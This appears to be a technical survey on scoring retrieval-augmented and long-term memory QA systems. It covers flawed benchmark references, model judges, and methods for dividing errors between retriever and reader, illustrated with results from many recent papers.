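*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) examined the 500 questions of LongMemEval-S while testing a commercial memory product. In the first run with Grok 4.6 as reader, 24 answers were marked wrong. Among this reader's failures in two runs, Chanhnourack listed eight questions with doubtful reference answers. One reference answer was plainly wrong, giving "15 weeks" between two events that the user had dated 81 days apart. The other seven were borderline. One of these expects a total of $720, which is right only if it includes a $500 workshop that, by the user's dates, took place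 after the question was asked.

Chanhnourack separated the eight disputed questions from the reader's own errors, such as choosing a distractor when the right evidence was in the text. The reader's first run had 17 wrong answers on the other 492 questions. The published scores still include all 500 questions, which is safer because testers who delete disputed questions can raise their own product's score.

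The list is one person's judgement. Chanhnourack first classed the workshop question as a plain defect, believing that the $500 fee appeared nowhere in the text, but a later check found it there. The audit also started with one reader's failures, so it could not find a wrong reference answer that this reader matched.

The same report shows that the leading scores differ by little more than the noise in the judging. GPT-4o judged one set of 500 answers twice and changed three verdicts. It gave a Claude Opus reader 479 points and a GPT-6.1 Sol reader 474. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, the order reversed, with the Opus reader at 469 and the Sol reader at 471.

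One response to bad references is to show the judge the source. Yadav (2026), in *MemStrata*, had GPT-5.5 read the full conversation and review the reference before it saw the system's answer. The same 1,540 LoCoMo answers scored 78.25% against the reference alone and 90.91% with the source. On LongMemEval, the score rose from 92.6% to 95.0%. Yadav was testing a commercial product, and no person checked the extra credit the judge gave. The 12.7-point LoCoMo gain is slightly above the 4 to 11 points that Yu and colleagues' annotators restored on that benchmark, so the judge may have been somewhat generous.

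### A scoring procedure

These findings suggest the following steps.

1. Decide which part of the response to score, and extract it in the same way for every system. On LoCoMo, Chanhnourack found that one change to a system raised token F1 by 2.0 points when the whole response counted, and by nothing when only the final answer line did.
2. Compute exact match, with aliases where the dataset has them.
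3. Run a model judge on the same answers, and record its version and prompt. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) is a good model. It supplies the aliases, allows extra details that do not contradict the answer, and rejects a response that lists several candidates without choosing one. A few answers known to be right or wrong will show whether the judge works at all.
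4. Read a sample of the answers on which exact match and the judge disagree, with the question, the reference and the retrieved text at hand. Sort them into right answers, wrong answers, ambiguous questions and defective references.
5. Read a second sample from the answers that both methods rejected. Disagreements mostly expose a judge that is too lenient, because exact match rejects nearly everything that a harsh judge rejects. A judge like the one on LoCoMo would pass the fourth step with few visible mistakes.

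Suppose exact match accepts 520 of 1,000 answers, and the judge accepts those and 180 more. The evaluator reads 100 of the 180 and finds 90 right, then reads 100 of the 300 that both rejected and finds 15 right. The estimated number of right answers is

520 + 0.90 × 180 + 0.15 × 300 = 727,

or 72.7%, with a sampling error of about 2 points either way. The reader and retriever together have about 273 errors to explain, where exact match alone would have given 480.

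The evaluator should report the exact match of 52.0%, the judge's 70.0%, and the estimate from the samples together. Exact match allows comparison with older papers and doesn't change when a company updates its model. The judge's figure is closer to the truth here, but another judge might give a different one.

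## Dividing the errors between retriever and reader

Each scored question falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the retriever found an accepted answer and whether the reader answered correctly. Counting the questions in each group gives a first estimate of how many errors come from each stage, but the estimate depends on assumptions that often fail.

### The accuracy identity

Suppose a test has N questions, and the retriever finds an accepted answer for M of them. Answer recall is r = M/N. Let a₁ be the *conditional reader accuracy*, the share of those M questions that the reader answers correctly, and let a₀ be its accuracy on the other N − M. The reader gets M·a₁ + (N − M)·a₀ questions right, and dividing by N gives

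accuracy = r·a₁ + (1 − r)·a₀

This holds for any system and any scoring method, provided that r describes the text the reader actually received.

An extractive reader can only copy from the retrieved text, so under exact match a₀ is essentially zero and a₁ is accuracy divided by r. *ATTRICITE* (2026) uses this simplified formula for an agent that finds the paper a passage cites. The agent can only select papers that its searches returned, so its accuracy is exactly its recall times its selection accuracy when the cited paper is among the results.

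For DrQA on SQuAD questions, with the reader trained only on SQuAD, a₁ is 27.1/77.8, or about 35%. Out of every 1,000 questions, the retriever missed the answer to 222, the reader failed on 507 whose answers were in the retrieved articles, and the system answered 271 correctly. The next table applies the same calculation to the multitask reader, using the recall and exact match that Chen and colleagues report, with all figures in percentages.

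| Test set | Answer recall at 5 | Exact match | a₁ | Errors with the answer in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.8 | 29.8 | 38 | 68 |
| CuratedTREC | 86.0 | 25.4 | 30 | 81 |
| WebQuestions | 74.4 | 20.7 | 28 | 68 |
| WikiMovies | 70.3 | 36.5 | 52 | 53 |

In most errors on all four datasets, the answer string was somewhere in the five retrieved articles. WikiMovies had the worst retrieval but the best final score.

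For DPR on Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues report recall at 20 passages (78.4%) and at 100 (85.4%), but their reader worked best with 50. Recall at 50 must lie between the two, so a₁ is between 41.5/85.4 and 41.5/78.4, or about 49% to 53%. With BM25 as the retriever, the range is 44% to 55%. The ranges overlap, so the readers may have been about equally good and the gain may have come entirely from retrieving more answers.

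DPR's retriever thus missed the answer for 15 to 22 of every 100 questions, and its reader failed on another 37 to 44. Some of those reader failures are scoring errors. Kamalloo and colleagues' human judges scored DPR 13 points higher than exact match did, and most of that difference would count as reader error under the identity. Other reader failures occur because the retrieved passages contain the answer string without supporting it, and these are really retriever failures.

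### What DrQA's shortfall can show

DrQA's reader scored 49.4% when given the right article. If the retriever finds the answer 77.8% of the time, we might expect the whole system to score 0.778 × 0.494, or about 38%. It scored 27.1%, 11 points lower.

One possible cause is competition from wrong spans in the four extra articles, which would make the shortfall mostly a reader problem.

The shortfall could also come from a retriever problem that the string test hides. Recall of 77.8% means that one of the retrieved articles contained the answer string, even if it wasn't the article the question came from. If the retriever found the right article for only 55% of the questions, the product would be 0.55 × 0.494, or 27%, which would account for the whole shortfall.

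The prediction also assumes that the questions the retriever misses are as easy for the reader as the rest. If the retriever instead missed only questions that the reader would have answered correctly from the right article, the system would score 49.4 − 22.2 = 27.2%, almost exactly the observed figure. That pattern of misses is very unlikely, because a vague question is usually hard for both stages, but the published totals don't rule it out.

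The shortfall therefore shows that two rates measured on different inputs can't be multiplied to predict a system's accuracy, but it doesn't show which stage caused the 11-point loss. A test could determine this by giving the reader the right article alone, then the same article with the retriever's other four, for the same questions.

The same mismatch appears in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026), which separates evidence availability (whether the retriever finds the evidence) from evidence utilisation (measured by giving the model a long context). On a set of questions about news articles, the long context held every gold article plus 20 others, while the retriever had to search all 609 articles. Banerjee and colleagues state that the two conditions are not matched, and the results come from only 50 questions. Retrieval may well be the bottleneck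 there, but the reader had far fewer articles to sort through than the retriever did.

### When the reader answers without the text

A generative reader can answer correctly even when retrieval misses the answer, so its a₀ is not zero. The RAG model of Lewis and colleagues (2020) had an a₀ of 11.8% on Natural Questions. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) found on a multi-hop test that a capable model could still answer from its parametric knowledge when retrieval had missed the necessary evidence. Recall therefore does not set a ceiling on such readers, though this is often claimed. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), for example, says that recall at k "caps every reader metric downstream". With r = 0.80 and a₀ = 0.25, a reader that made no mistakes when the answer was retrieved would score 0.85.

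Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Retriever Inconsistencies in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, break the identity down further by asking whether the reader's own answer occurs in the text. They distinguish four kinds of degeneration:

- *Retriever error*: the text lacks the correct answer.
- *Extraction error*: the text contains the correct answer, but the reader gives a wrong one that also occurs there.
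- *Hallucination error*: the reader gives an answer that occurs nowhere in the text.
- *Lucky guess*: the text lacks the correct answer, and the reader hallucinates it anyway.

Among the questions whose text contains the answer, let e be the share with an extraction error and h₁ the share with a hallucination error. Among the rest, let h₀ be the share with a hallucination error and g the share of those hallucinations that are correct. Then

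a₁ = 1 − e − h₁

a₀ = h₀·g

If e = 0.18 and h₁ = 0.12, a₁ is 0.70. If half the answers to the remaining questions come from outside the text and half of those are right, a₀ is 0.25. The derivation assumes that each question has only one correct answer, apart from differences in wording.

Li and colleagues tested three language models, including a version of ChatGPT, with 15 ways of supplying text drawn from Google, Wikipedia and background passages the model wrote. With ChatGPT on Natural Questions, ten Wikipedia passages gave the highest accuracy (62.2%) and the top Google result gave the lowest (54.0%). Yet with the Google result, ChatGPT correctly answered 26% of the questions it got wrong with the Wikipedia passages.

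The reader made different mistakes even when the texts were similar. Li and colleagues compared two mixtures of Google and Wikipedia passages on questions where both mixtures contained the answer. With each mixture, the reader avoided roughly 30% of the extraction errors it made with the other. Whether a reader fails on a particular question therefore depends partly on incidental features of the surrounding text, so the four rates describe a system much better than they describe any single question.

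The hallucination rate is probably overestimated as well. Li and colleagues used exact string matching to decide whether an answer occurs in the text, so a correct answer counts as a hallucination if its wording differs from the text.

### Repairs that do not add up

Suppose a system has r = 0.80, a₁ = 0.70 and a₀ = 0.25, and the same reader scores 0.85 in an oracle condition. The system's accuracy is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.61. Dividing 0.61 by 0.80, as one would for an extractive reader, gives 0.76, which overstates a₁.

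| Change | r | a₁ | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.61 | |
| Perfect retrieval | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 9 |
| Reader at its oracle level | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 12 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 24 |

The system makes 39 errors per 100 questions, and 15 of them are on the 20 questions where the retriever missed the answer. Perfect retrieval would remove only 9 of those 15 errors, because the reader would still fail on 6 of the 20 questions even with the answer in the text.

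The separate gains add up to 21 points, but making both repairs gains 24. The extra 3 points come from the 20% of questions that need both repairs to reach the higher accuracy (0.20 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.03). The retriever therefore accounts for 9 of the 24 points if it is repaired first, and 12 if it is repaired second.

Some evaluations avoid this by fixing the order in advance. *WhenLoss* (2026) tests systems that compress long conversations into a memory and then retrieve from it. It scores answers based on the original evidence, on the whole memory, and on what the system retrieved. The drop between the first two scores measures what was lost in writing the memory, and the drop between the last two measures what was lost in retrieval. The two drops always add up to the total drop because they share the middle score, so the exact sum does not mean that the stages are independent. For one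 summarisation method, which compressed 121,000 tokens to 5,000, the reader got only 44% right even when given the whole memory, which means that much of the loss occurred before retrieval.

### Biases in the estimates

Questions whose answers are easy to find also tend to be easy to answer. In the invented case, the reader might reach only 0.55 on the questions the retriever missed, even when given the evidence. Perfect retrieval would then raise accuracy to 0.56 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.67, a gain of 6 points instead of 9. A better retriever can also make the same reader look worse. If recall rose to 0.90 because the retriever found evidence for half of the questions it had missed, a₁ would fall from 0.70 to 0.68. Evaluators comparing a₁ with oracle accuracy should compute both on the same questions.

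The oracle input is also shorter because it usually holds only the gold passages, while the retrieved input mixes them with distractors. The 15-point gap between 0.70 and 0.85 therefore reflects both how easily the reader is misled and how much misleading text the retriever returns. A shorter or better-ranked input might close part of the gap without any change to the reader.

Varying k does not separate these effects, because a larger k both raises recall and lengthens the input. *Found but Not Read* (2026), a study of models that read document pages, instead varies recall while always giving the reader 16 pages. It replaces gold pages in the retrieved set with pages that the retriever had ranked below the top 16. Every document question appears at every level of recall, so differences in question difficulty do not affect the comparison.

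Questions the model can answer without retrieval inflate a₁. Suppose the model in the invented example can answer a quarter of the questions closed-book, and that this share is the same whether or not the retriever finds the answer. Of every 100 questions whose answer the retriever found, the reader gets 70 right, but it could have answered 25 of those without the text. It gets 45 of the other 75 right, or 60%. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) separates these two groups of questions and reports that a model with 7 billion parameters reached only 14.6% exact match on questions it could not answer alone, even when given the right passage.

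When the reader is an agent that can search again, r depends on the reader as well as the retriever. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026), which tests its makers' own memory engine on LongMemEval, compares two such readers. The stronger one judged its evidence insufficient more than twice as often and so answered from 40% more material. Its 2-point lead came partly from retrieving more. With the second search disabled, the engine and a mid-effort reader scored 93.8%. Allowing a second search added 1.2 points, and 8.9 points on a harder test with a much longer history.

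### Naming a cause for each wrong answer

The identity gives shares of the errors for a whole test, but someone repairing a system usually wants to know the cause of each error. A common method runs through a list of checks and attributes each error to the first check that fails.

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts errors into three types. In a *retrieval failure*, no retrieved text came from the gold source. In a *packing failure*, the answer was lost when the system assembled the final input. In a *generation failure*, the answer was in the input but the model still got the question wrong. When the retriever returned more texts, gold evidence reached the reader more often, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of texts and then declined. Retrieving more texts can therefore turn retrieval failures into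 generation failures without improving the system.

The division also depends on the threshold for successful retrieval. *RAGExplorer* (2026) counts retrieval as successful once the retriever has found 70% of the evidence, on the grounds that systems often answer correctly from part of it. It attributes failures that pass all the earlier checks to the generation stage, so an error can be attributed to the reader even when the retriever missed the decisive fact.

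These labels are hard to validate because nobody knows the true cause of an ordinary error. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, solved this by planting a fault at a known hop while an agent answered three-hop MuSiQue questions. They let the agent continue from there, then tested whether several diagnostic methods could find the fault.

A method based on evidence coverage attributed the failure to hop 1 in 96% of all cases, so its 91% accuracy on failures that began there means little. It identified none of the failures that began at hops 2 and 3. A language model judge and a method that tries out repairs correctly located only 25% to 48% of those later failures. In a larger run with corrupted passages at the second hop, the judge was right 49% of the time and the repair method 59%, but with 51 cases this difference could easily be chance. An agent's later searches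 can repair or hide an early error, so it is hard to tell from the finished record where the error began.

### The four-condition protocol

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposes running every question under four conditions, with the same model, instructions and scoring:

- *No evidence*: the model gets only the question, as in a closed-book condition.
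- *Full context*: the model gets a long text that includes all the evidence along with distractors.
- *Retrieved*: the model gets the parts of that text which a retriever selected.
- *Oracle*: the model gets only the gold passages.

If S is the score under each condition, the *recovered fraction* for condition c (full context or retrieved) is

R_c = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

The denominator is how much accuracy the evidence can add for this model, and the numerator is how much the retrieved evidence actually added. In the invented example, with a closed-book accuracy of 0.25, retrieval achieves (0.61 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25), or 60%, of the possible gain.

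All three scores (without evidence, with context and with oracle evidence) are necessary. Xia gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with context, where one scores 0.10 without evidence and the other 0.50. Context therefore adds 0.50 to the first system's score but only 0.10 to the second's. Two other systems might both gain 0.30 from their context, but if oracle evidence could add 0.40 for one and 0.80 for the other, the first achieved 75% of its possible gain and the second 38%.

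The formula is invalid when the oracle score is no higher than the no-evidence score, because there is then no advantage to recover. This can happen because the model already knows the answers, or because the gold passages leave out a neighbouring sentence that the model needs. Xia sorted 200 HotpotQA questions into 38 groups by type, and for each of the three main models the formula was invalid for 9 or 10 groups, all made up of comparison questions. A recovered fraction can also exceed 1, because the gold passages are a reference point and not an upper limit.

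Xia tested five open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on a synthetic dataset and on versions of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, collecting 18,000 answers. The retriever was a keyword search that returned three chunks. The table gives the token F1 of Qwen3-14B.

| Dataset | No evidence | Full context | Retrieved | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.008 | 0.526 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
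| HotpotQA | 0.301 | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.795 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.274 | 0.560 | 0.400 | 0.735 |

On the synthetic questions, the retriever found nearly all the evidence, and the model failed mainly when it had to find the same evidence in a long text. On the two multi-hop datasets, the model did better with the long text than with the three retrieved chunks, which often left out part of the evidence. All five models showed both patterns. The gap between the oracle score and 1 (about 0.2 on HotpotQA) is due to the reader, the questions or the scoring, so no retriever could close it.

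A stronger retriever narrowed the gap with full context but did not close it. When Xia used dense retrieval and 16 chunks, Qwen3-14B's score with retrieved text rose from 0.558 to 0.622 on HotpotQA and from 0.400 to 0.469 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, still below its full-context scores. This is weak evidence against retrieval in general, because the full context here always contains the evidence and fits into the model's input, whereas all of Wikipedia would not fit.

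The recovered fractions depend on how they are calculated. Xia computes them for each group of questions, drops the groups where the oracle did not help, and averages the rest. For Qwen3-14B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, this gives 53% for full context and 37% for retrieval, while applying the formula to the overall scores in the table gives 62% and 27%. The synthetic set has 200 questions in 134 groups, so many groups contain only one question. Dropping groups also tends to keep those where the oracle helped by chance. The four raw scores are easier to interpret than the single fraction, and Xia reports both.

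### Successive oracles

An oracle condition shows that the reader failed despite having the evidence, but it doesn't show which step went wrong. Completing progressively more of the steps for the model can help locate the error.

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) divided the errors between retriever and reader for assistants that remember a user's preferences. They tested Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations, with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini as the reader. They collected 722 cases where the assistant could state a preference when asked directly but ignored it in a relevant task. For example, it could confirm that the user has a pollen allergy, then plan a spring picnic without considering the allergy.

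They reran each case with the original piece of conversation in the input. If the assistant now took the preference into account, they classed the case as a *retrieval failure*. If it still failed, they stated the preference outright ("This user has a pollen allergy") and ran the case again. If the assistant then succeeded, they classed the case as a *comprehension failure*, because it had been unable to work out the preference from the conversation. If it failed again, they classed the case as an *application failure*.

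The table gives the share of each kind of failure, in percent, according to how the user had expressed the preference.

| Failure | Stated directly (273 cases) | Mentioned in passing (168 cases) | Only implied by behaviour (281 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 48.7 | 11.3 | 24.9 | 30.7 |
| Comprehension | 34.8 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 53.0 |
| Application | 16.5 | 19.0 | 14.2 | 16.2 |

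An ordinary two-stage split would have counted both comprehension and application failures as reader errors, though they need different fixes. In the retrieval failures, the assistant failed to find a preference that it had found when the question named it. A request for a picnic spot doesn't resemble a conversation about sneezing, so the search missed that conversation.

The retrieval share may be somewhat too high. The sample contained only cases that had failed once, and some would probably succeed on a second attempt with no help. The method would count those as retrieval failures. Rerunning the cases under the original condition would give a baseline success rate to subtract.

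The same stepwise test works for factual questions. For "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", an evaluator could first supply the two gold paragraphs, then only the facts that Sam Nujoma was the first president and that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. A model that fails with the paragraphs but succeeds with the facts has trouble extracting the facts from the paragraphs. A model that fails with both either cannot combine the facts or is not following the instructions.

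Replacing the reader is another way to isolate the last step. *MaSRead* (2026) decoded the facts that a memory store returned in 100 test cases and used a simple fixed rule to combine them, which gave the right answer 99% of the time. A language model given the same facts was right 40% of the time. The facts were sufficient, so the model's errors came from combining them. But the same model reached 94% when it read the full text in one piece, so the form of the returned facts may have contributed to the errors.

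A model can fail to apply a text it has understood. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of AI systems for financial research, found that a company disclosure had less influence on a model's overall judgment as the surrounding text grew, even though the model could still retrieve the disclosure when a question named it. Feng and colleagues found comprehension failures three times as common as application failures, but their oracles added only one short text to the input, so their setup would reveal few of the application failures that appear only in a long context.

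## How often readers fail with the evidence supplied

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, by Banerjee and colleagues, and *MemTrace*, by Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), reach opposite conclusions. In *MemTrace*, when the tested systems failed, the evidence had been available about ten times as often as it had been missing. Both teams either checked whether the evidence was available or guaranteed that it was before attributing failures to retrieval or reading. Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as available evidence, which can be a passage that settles the question, a passage that happens to contain the answer string, or a long conversation that includes the relevant sentence.

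### Errors despite sufficient context

Joren and colleagues ran five models from 2024 on the question–context pairs they had labelled by hand. A little over half of the contexts were sufficient. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
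| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

The top three models failed on 14% to 18% of the questions with sufficient context and were only a question or two apart. When they failed, Claude mostly abstained, while the other two mostly gave wrong answers. All five models are out of date, so these rates are a poor guide to current readers.

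Joren and colleagues then used their automatic rater to sort the questions in three larger datasets by whether the context was sufficient. FreshQA has questions about changing facts and lists web pages that support the answers. For HotpotQA, they retrieved five documents per question from Wikipedia, and for MuSiQue they used the 20 paragraphs supplied with each question. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers with sufficient context, then with insufficient context.

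| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Gemma, the smallest model, failed on about three quarters of the FreshQA and MuSiQue questions with sufficient context, but did nearly as well as the other models on HotpotQA. Joren and colleagues attribute this to HotpotQA's shorter contexts.

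Rating errors account for some of the failures. Suppose a fifth of the MuSiQue contexts that the rater called sufficient were not, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered those questions correctly 49.5% of the time, as it did the ones labelled insufficient. Its accuracy on the truly sufficient contexts would then be (83.4 − 0.2 × 49.5) / 0.8, or about 92%, and its failure rate would fall from 17% to 8%. The same correction on HotpotQA would lower the failure rate from 33% to 28%. Joren and colleagues read some of the failures and found reference answers that contradicted the source, and models that did not combine the facts or do the arithmetic. In many cases they could not tell what had gone wrong.

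The HotpotQA test is the closest of the three to ordinary open-domain question answering, because a retriever searched Wikipedia. The rater judged about 44% of HotpotQA contexts sufficient, and GPT-4o failed on roughly 35 of every 100 questions, 12 with sufficient context and 23 without. Although more of the failures came with insufficient context, better reading could gain more than better retrieval. GPT-4o already answered 59.5% of the questions with insufficient context correctly, for example by guessing between two options or by filling the gap from parametric knowledge. If better retrieval raised that to the 71.9% it reached with sufficient context, the gain would be 0.56 × 12.4, or 7 points. Perfect reading of the contexts that were already sufficient would gain 12 points. For Gemma, the two gains would be about the same, 15 and 16 points.

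### Small models and a doubtful oracle

The worst result for readers comes from *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, which covers five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. The oracle test included only the four models with up to 7 billion parameters, all compressed to 4-bit precision. The paper used 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. The experiment first ran each model without any supplied text and classed a question as *known* if the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer. The table gives the percentage of exact matches on the other questions.

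| Condition | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five or so passages from a dense retriever | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Oracle passage in first place | 0.0 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |

The paper concludes that even perfect retrieval would be wasted on such models at least 85% of the time. Exact-match scoring overstates the failures, since counting wordy and partial answers as correct raises the 7B model's score to about 21%. The larger doubt is about the oracle, which is only a passage that contains the answer, taken from a collection of 500,000 passages, or about 2% of English Wikipedia.

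The sampling kept or dropped whole articles, so the article a question was written about had roughly a 2% chance of being in the collection. Many facts appear in more than one article, but if ten articles stated the fact, the chance that the collection included at least one of them would be 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The collection had a passage containing the answer string for 75.6% of the questions. On these assumptions, only about a quarter of the oracle passages support the answer, and the rest mention the right name or year in a different context.

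The retrieval results also suggest that many passages containing the answer don't answer the question. The dense retriever found an answer-bearing passage in its top 20 for only 22.9% of the questions, although one existed for 75.6%. A passage that actually answered the question would usually rank in the top 20. HotpotQA questions normally need two paragraphs, which a single 100-word passage can hardly supply, yet the 7B model did slightly better on them (16.9%) than on Natural Questions (12.5%).

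If only a quarter of the passages support the answer, a careful reader could not score much above 25%, and 14.6% to 21% is not far below that. Dropping the 15% of oracle passages with the lowest scores changed the results by no more than a point, but that would not help if most of the passages were bad. Kochergin and Konovalov's Qwen3-4B, a newer model with fewer parameters, did far better when a judge had found the answer in the retrieved text. A reading like Setiawan's of 100 or 200 of the oracle passages would show whether most of them support the answer.

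The results on known questions are easier to trust, though they concern a different weakness. The 7B model lost 41.6% of its correct answers when given the oracle passage, and 51.2% when given passages from ordinary dense retrieval. The default prompt told the model to answer from the context, but letting the 3B model fall back on its own knowledge made almost no difference (12.5% against 12.0%, compared with 19.5% with no text at all). Small models of that generation were therefore easily misled by text that did not answer the question, but it is still unknown how well they used text that did.

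### Evidence within reach of a memory system

Long and colleagues tested 13 memory systems with questions about 20 users. The questions ask for the current state of a fact, an earlier state, or how the fact changed over time. On a sample of 300 questions, a simple embedding search found the conversation session with the evidence for 279 and missed it for 21. The memory system that uses the same kind of search answered 59 of those 279 correctly and failed on 220. The claim that unused evidence is ten times as common as missing evidence comes from the ratio of 220 to 21.

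The 12 other systems failed on 69% to 88% of the same 279 questions. Long and colleagues then tested GPT-4o mini, which writes the answers for most of the systems, on the questions each system had failed, giving it only the gold evidence. It answered 80% to 84% of them correctly.

This last result makes the headline hard to accept as a claim about reading, because the model could use the evidence in four out of five cases once it had a clean version. When the original conversation corrected an answer, Feng and colleagues counted a *retrieval* failure, while Long and colleagues count the same outcome as a failure to use evidence. A system may find the right session but pass the reader only a fragment of it, or a summary that leaves out the date. Long and colleagues acknowledge this and call the tenfold ratio a directional finding that depends on their choice of retriever.

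Three of the systems do no retrieval and put the whole visible history into the model's input. They failed on 80% to 83% of the 279 questions, even though the input always contained the evidence. This is strong evidence of reader failure, but only for reading a long history with fairly small models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3.5-35B).

### Evidence that retrieval is the limit

Banerjee and colleagues measured how often a retriever finds all the facts a question needs. They used MultiHop-RAG, a set of 2,255 answerable questions about 609 news articles, where each question depends on two to four annotated facts. They split the articles into 6,296 chunks of up to 256 tokens and ranked them with an OpenAI embedding model. The top 10 chunks contained at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. For questions that require an inference across articles,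 the top 10 contained all the facts 8% of the time. The top 100 chunks nearly always contained at least one fact, and contained all of them for 71% of the questions.

Banerjee and colleagues call the 19% a ceiling on what any faithful reader can achieve with 10 chunks, provided that every annotated fact is necessary and no other passage states it. Their pilot shows that the ceiling does not apply to correct answers. The top 10 chunks contained every fact for 28% of the pilot's 50 questions, but GPT-5 answered 60% correctly. The table gives the models' accuracy in the pilot, in percent, when they had to return only an answer.

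| | Top 10 chunks | Top 200 chunks | Gold articles and 20 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with every fact in the input | 28 | 90 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 78 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36 | 68 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 70 | 80 |

Although the retriever and the long input draw on unmatched pools of articles and each question is worth 2 points, the results for 200 chunks are still informative. Those chunks total about 51,000 tokens, close to the long input's 58,000, so the two conditions supply nearly the same evidence. Going from 10 to 200 chunks recovered 18 of GPT-5's 22 missing points, all 32 of Claude's, and 26 of Gemini's 36, which supports the claim that incomplete retrieval causes the gap.

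With every gold article in the input, the models still failed on 18% to 32% of the questions, between a third and a half as many failures as they had with 10 chunks. This does not support the "not reading" half of the title. Some of the failures will be scoring errors, because the pilot matches answer strings.

Banerjee and colleagues also ran a test in which the retriever and the long input drew on the same 11 research papers. Each question referred to one paper by an author's name or a few words of its title. With the full papers, five models scored 0.59 to 0.70 on the 38 answerable questions, as graded by a model judge. The best version with three retrieved paragraphs scored 0.05 to 0.13 lower, partly because the models declined to answer more often. That drop is smaller than the 0.30 to 0.41 by which the models fell short of a perfect score even with the full papers.

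Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of collection size in *MEGAMEM*. They asked GPT-5.4 a set of 400 questions about a company's internal documents and increased the collection from 20 million to 250 million tokens, while keeping the limit on the reader's evidence at 4,096 tokens. They then repeated the test with the gold evidence instead of the retrieved evidence. The two versions of their system differ in how they condense documents for searching. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

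| Evidence | 20 million tokens | 60 million | 250 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler version, retrieved | 84.0 | 78.25 | 73.5 |
| Simpler version, gold | 82.5 | 84.0 | 82.25 |
| Fuller version, retrieved | 70.25 | 66.0 | 56.25 |
| Fuller version, gold | 85.75 | 85.0 | 83.75 |

Accuracy with gold evidence hardly changed, while accuracy with retrieved evidence fell by 10.5 and 14 points. Both drops are well outside the noise between single runs, which can be roughly judged from the gold rows: they should not depend on how the system condenses documents, yet they differ by up to 3.25 points. In the simpler version, the share of gold documents the system recovered fell from 84% to 67% over the same range.

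Retrieval therefore explains why the system got worse as the collection grew, but not most of the errors in the simpler version. Even at the largest size, GPT-5.4 failed on 26.5% of that version's questions with retrieved evidence and on 17.75% with gold evidence. In the fuller version at that size, it failed on 43.75% with retrieved evidence and 16.25% with gold evidence, so most of the errors there come from retrieval.

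Changing the search can also move errors from one stage to the other. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 51 questions about a 780-page government financial report. With a single dense search, they attributed 13 failures to evidence that did not reach the model and 14 to answers with figures that were not in the retrieved text. When the model could search the same index repeatedly, failures of the first kind fell to 5 but those of the second rose to 21, and accuracy rose only from 15.7% to 27.5%. The failure counts are rough, since by another of their measures, the single search found a gold page for only 4.3% of the questions.

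### How much current readers differ

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same 1,452 questions about charts, tables and mixed layouts in PDF documents, which the models saw as page images. When given only the gold pages, the models' accuracy ranged from 39.1% for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to 81.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, with partly correct answers counted as half.

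Sourati and colleagues then gave each model the top three pages from a retriever. For 886 questions, those three included every gold page, so the only change from giving the gold pages alone was one or two extra pages. On these questions, the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the gold pages alone, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Flash 25.9 points lower. In 87% of the Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

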